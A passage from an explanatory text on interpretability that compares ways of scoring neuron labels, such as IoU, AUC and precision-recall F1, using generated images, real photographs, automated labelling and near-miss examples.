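When only the generated pictures are marked as dogs, the perfect label gets a very low IoU, because the 1,000 dogs among the controls count as errors. AUC barely falls, which is why evaluators who generate their inputs prefer to use AUC or a difference in averages. But AUC barely falls because it is insensitive to missing labels in general, so "poodle" gets exactly the same score as "dog".

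Generated images have an advantage over photographs when concepts usually occur together. A researcher who can't tell whether a neuron responds to lamps or to bedrooms could generate images of lamps in offices, on pavements and against a plain background. The image model may add a bed anyway, so someone would still have to check the images.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combining them into F1, much as Huang and colleagues did with text. Neither measure needs a fully annotated dataset, since precision requires only examples of the concept, which the generator supplies, and recall requires labels only for inputs that activate the neuron, which people can check with little effort.

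| Label | Precision, generated pictures | Recall, real photographs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| poodle | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| animal | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

The combination ranks the three labels correctly, but precision depends on what the image model tends to generate. If two thirds of its pictures for "animal" showed dogs, the precision of "animal" would double to 0.67 and its F1 would rise to 0.80, even though neither the neuron nor the photographs had changed.

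Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest having a separate model label every image, including the controls. This fills in the missing labels, but for a rare concept, even a small error rate can make most of the marks wrong. If a concept occurs in 0.1% of images and the model wrongly marks 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven marks will be wrong.

Evaluators can also replace some of the random comparison inputs with near misses. For example, a neuron that responds only to dogs might be labelled "animal". Images of cats and wolves would then be much more informative than images of buildings, because the label fits them but the neuron stays inactive. If the label were "poodle", terriers would be the useful test, because they activate the neuron although the label doesn't fit. Similarly, in text, sentences containing "2001" would quickly expose the false positives in the label "the years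 2000 and 2001".

Near misses are much more common in such a test than in the dataset, so a label scores lower than it would on ordinary inputs. A researcher who wants an overall score has to weight them by how often they occur in the dataset, as guided sampling does. To choose between two candidate labels, it may be enough to test the inputs on which they disagree. For "dog" and "animal", those are the animals that aren't dogs, and a few dozen photographs of them would usually show which label fits better.
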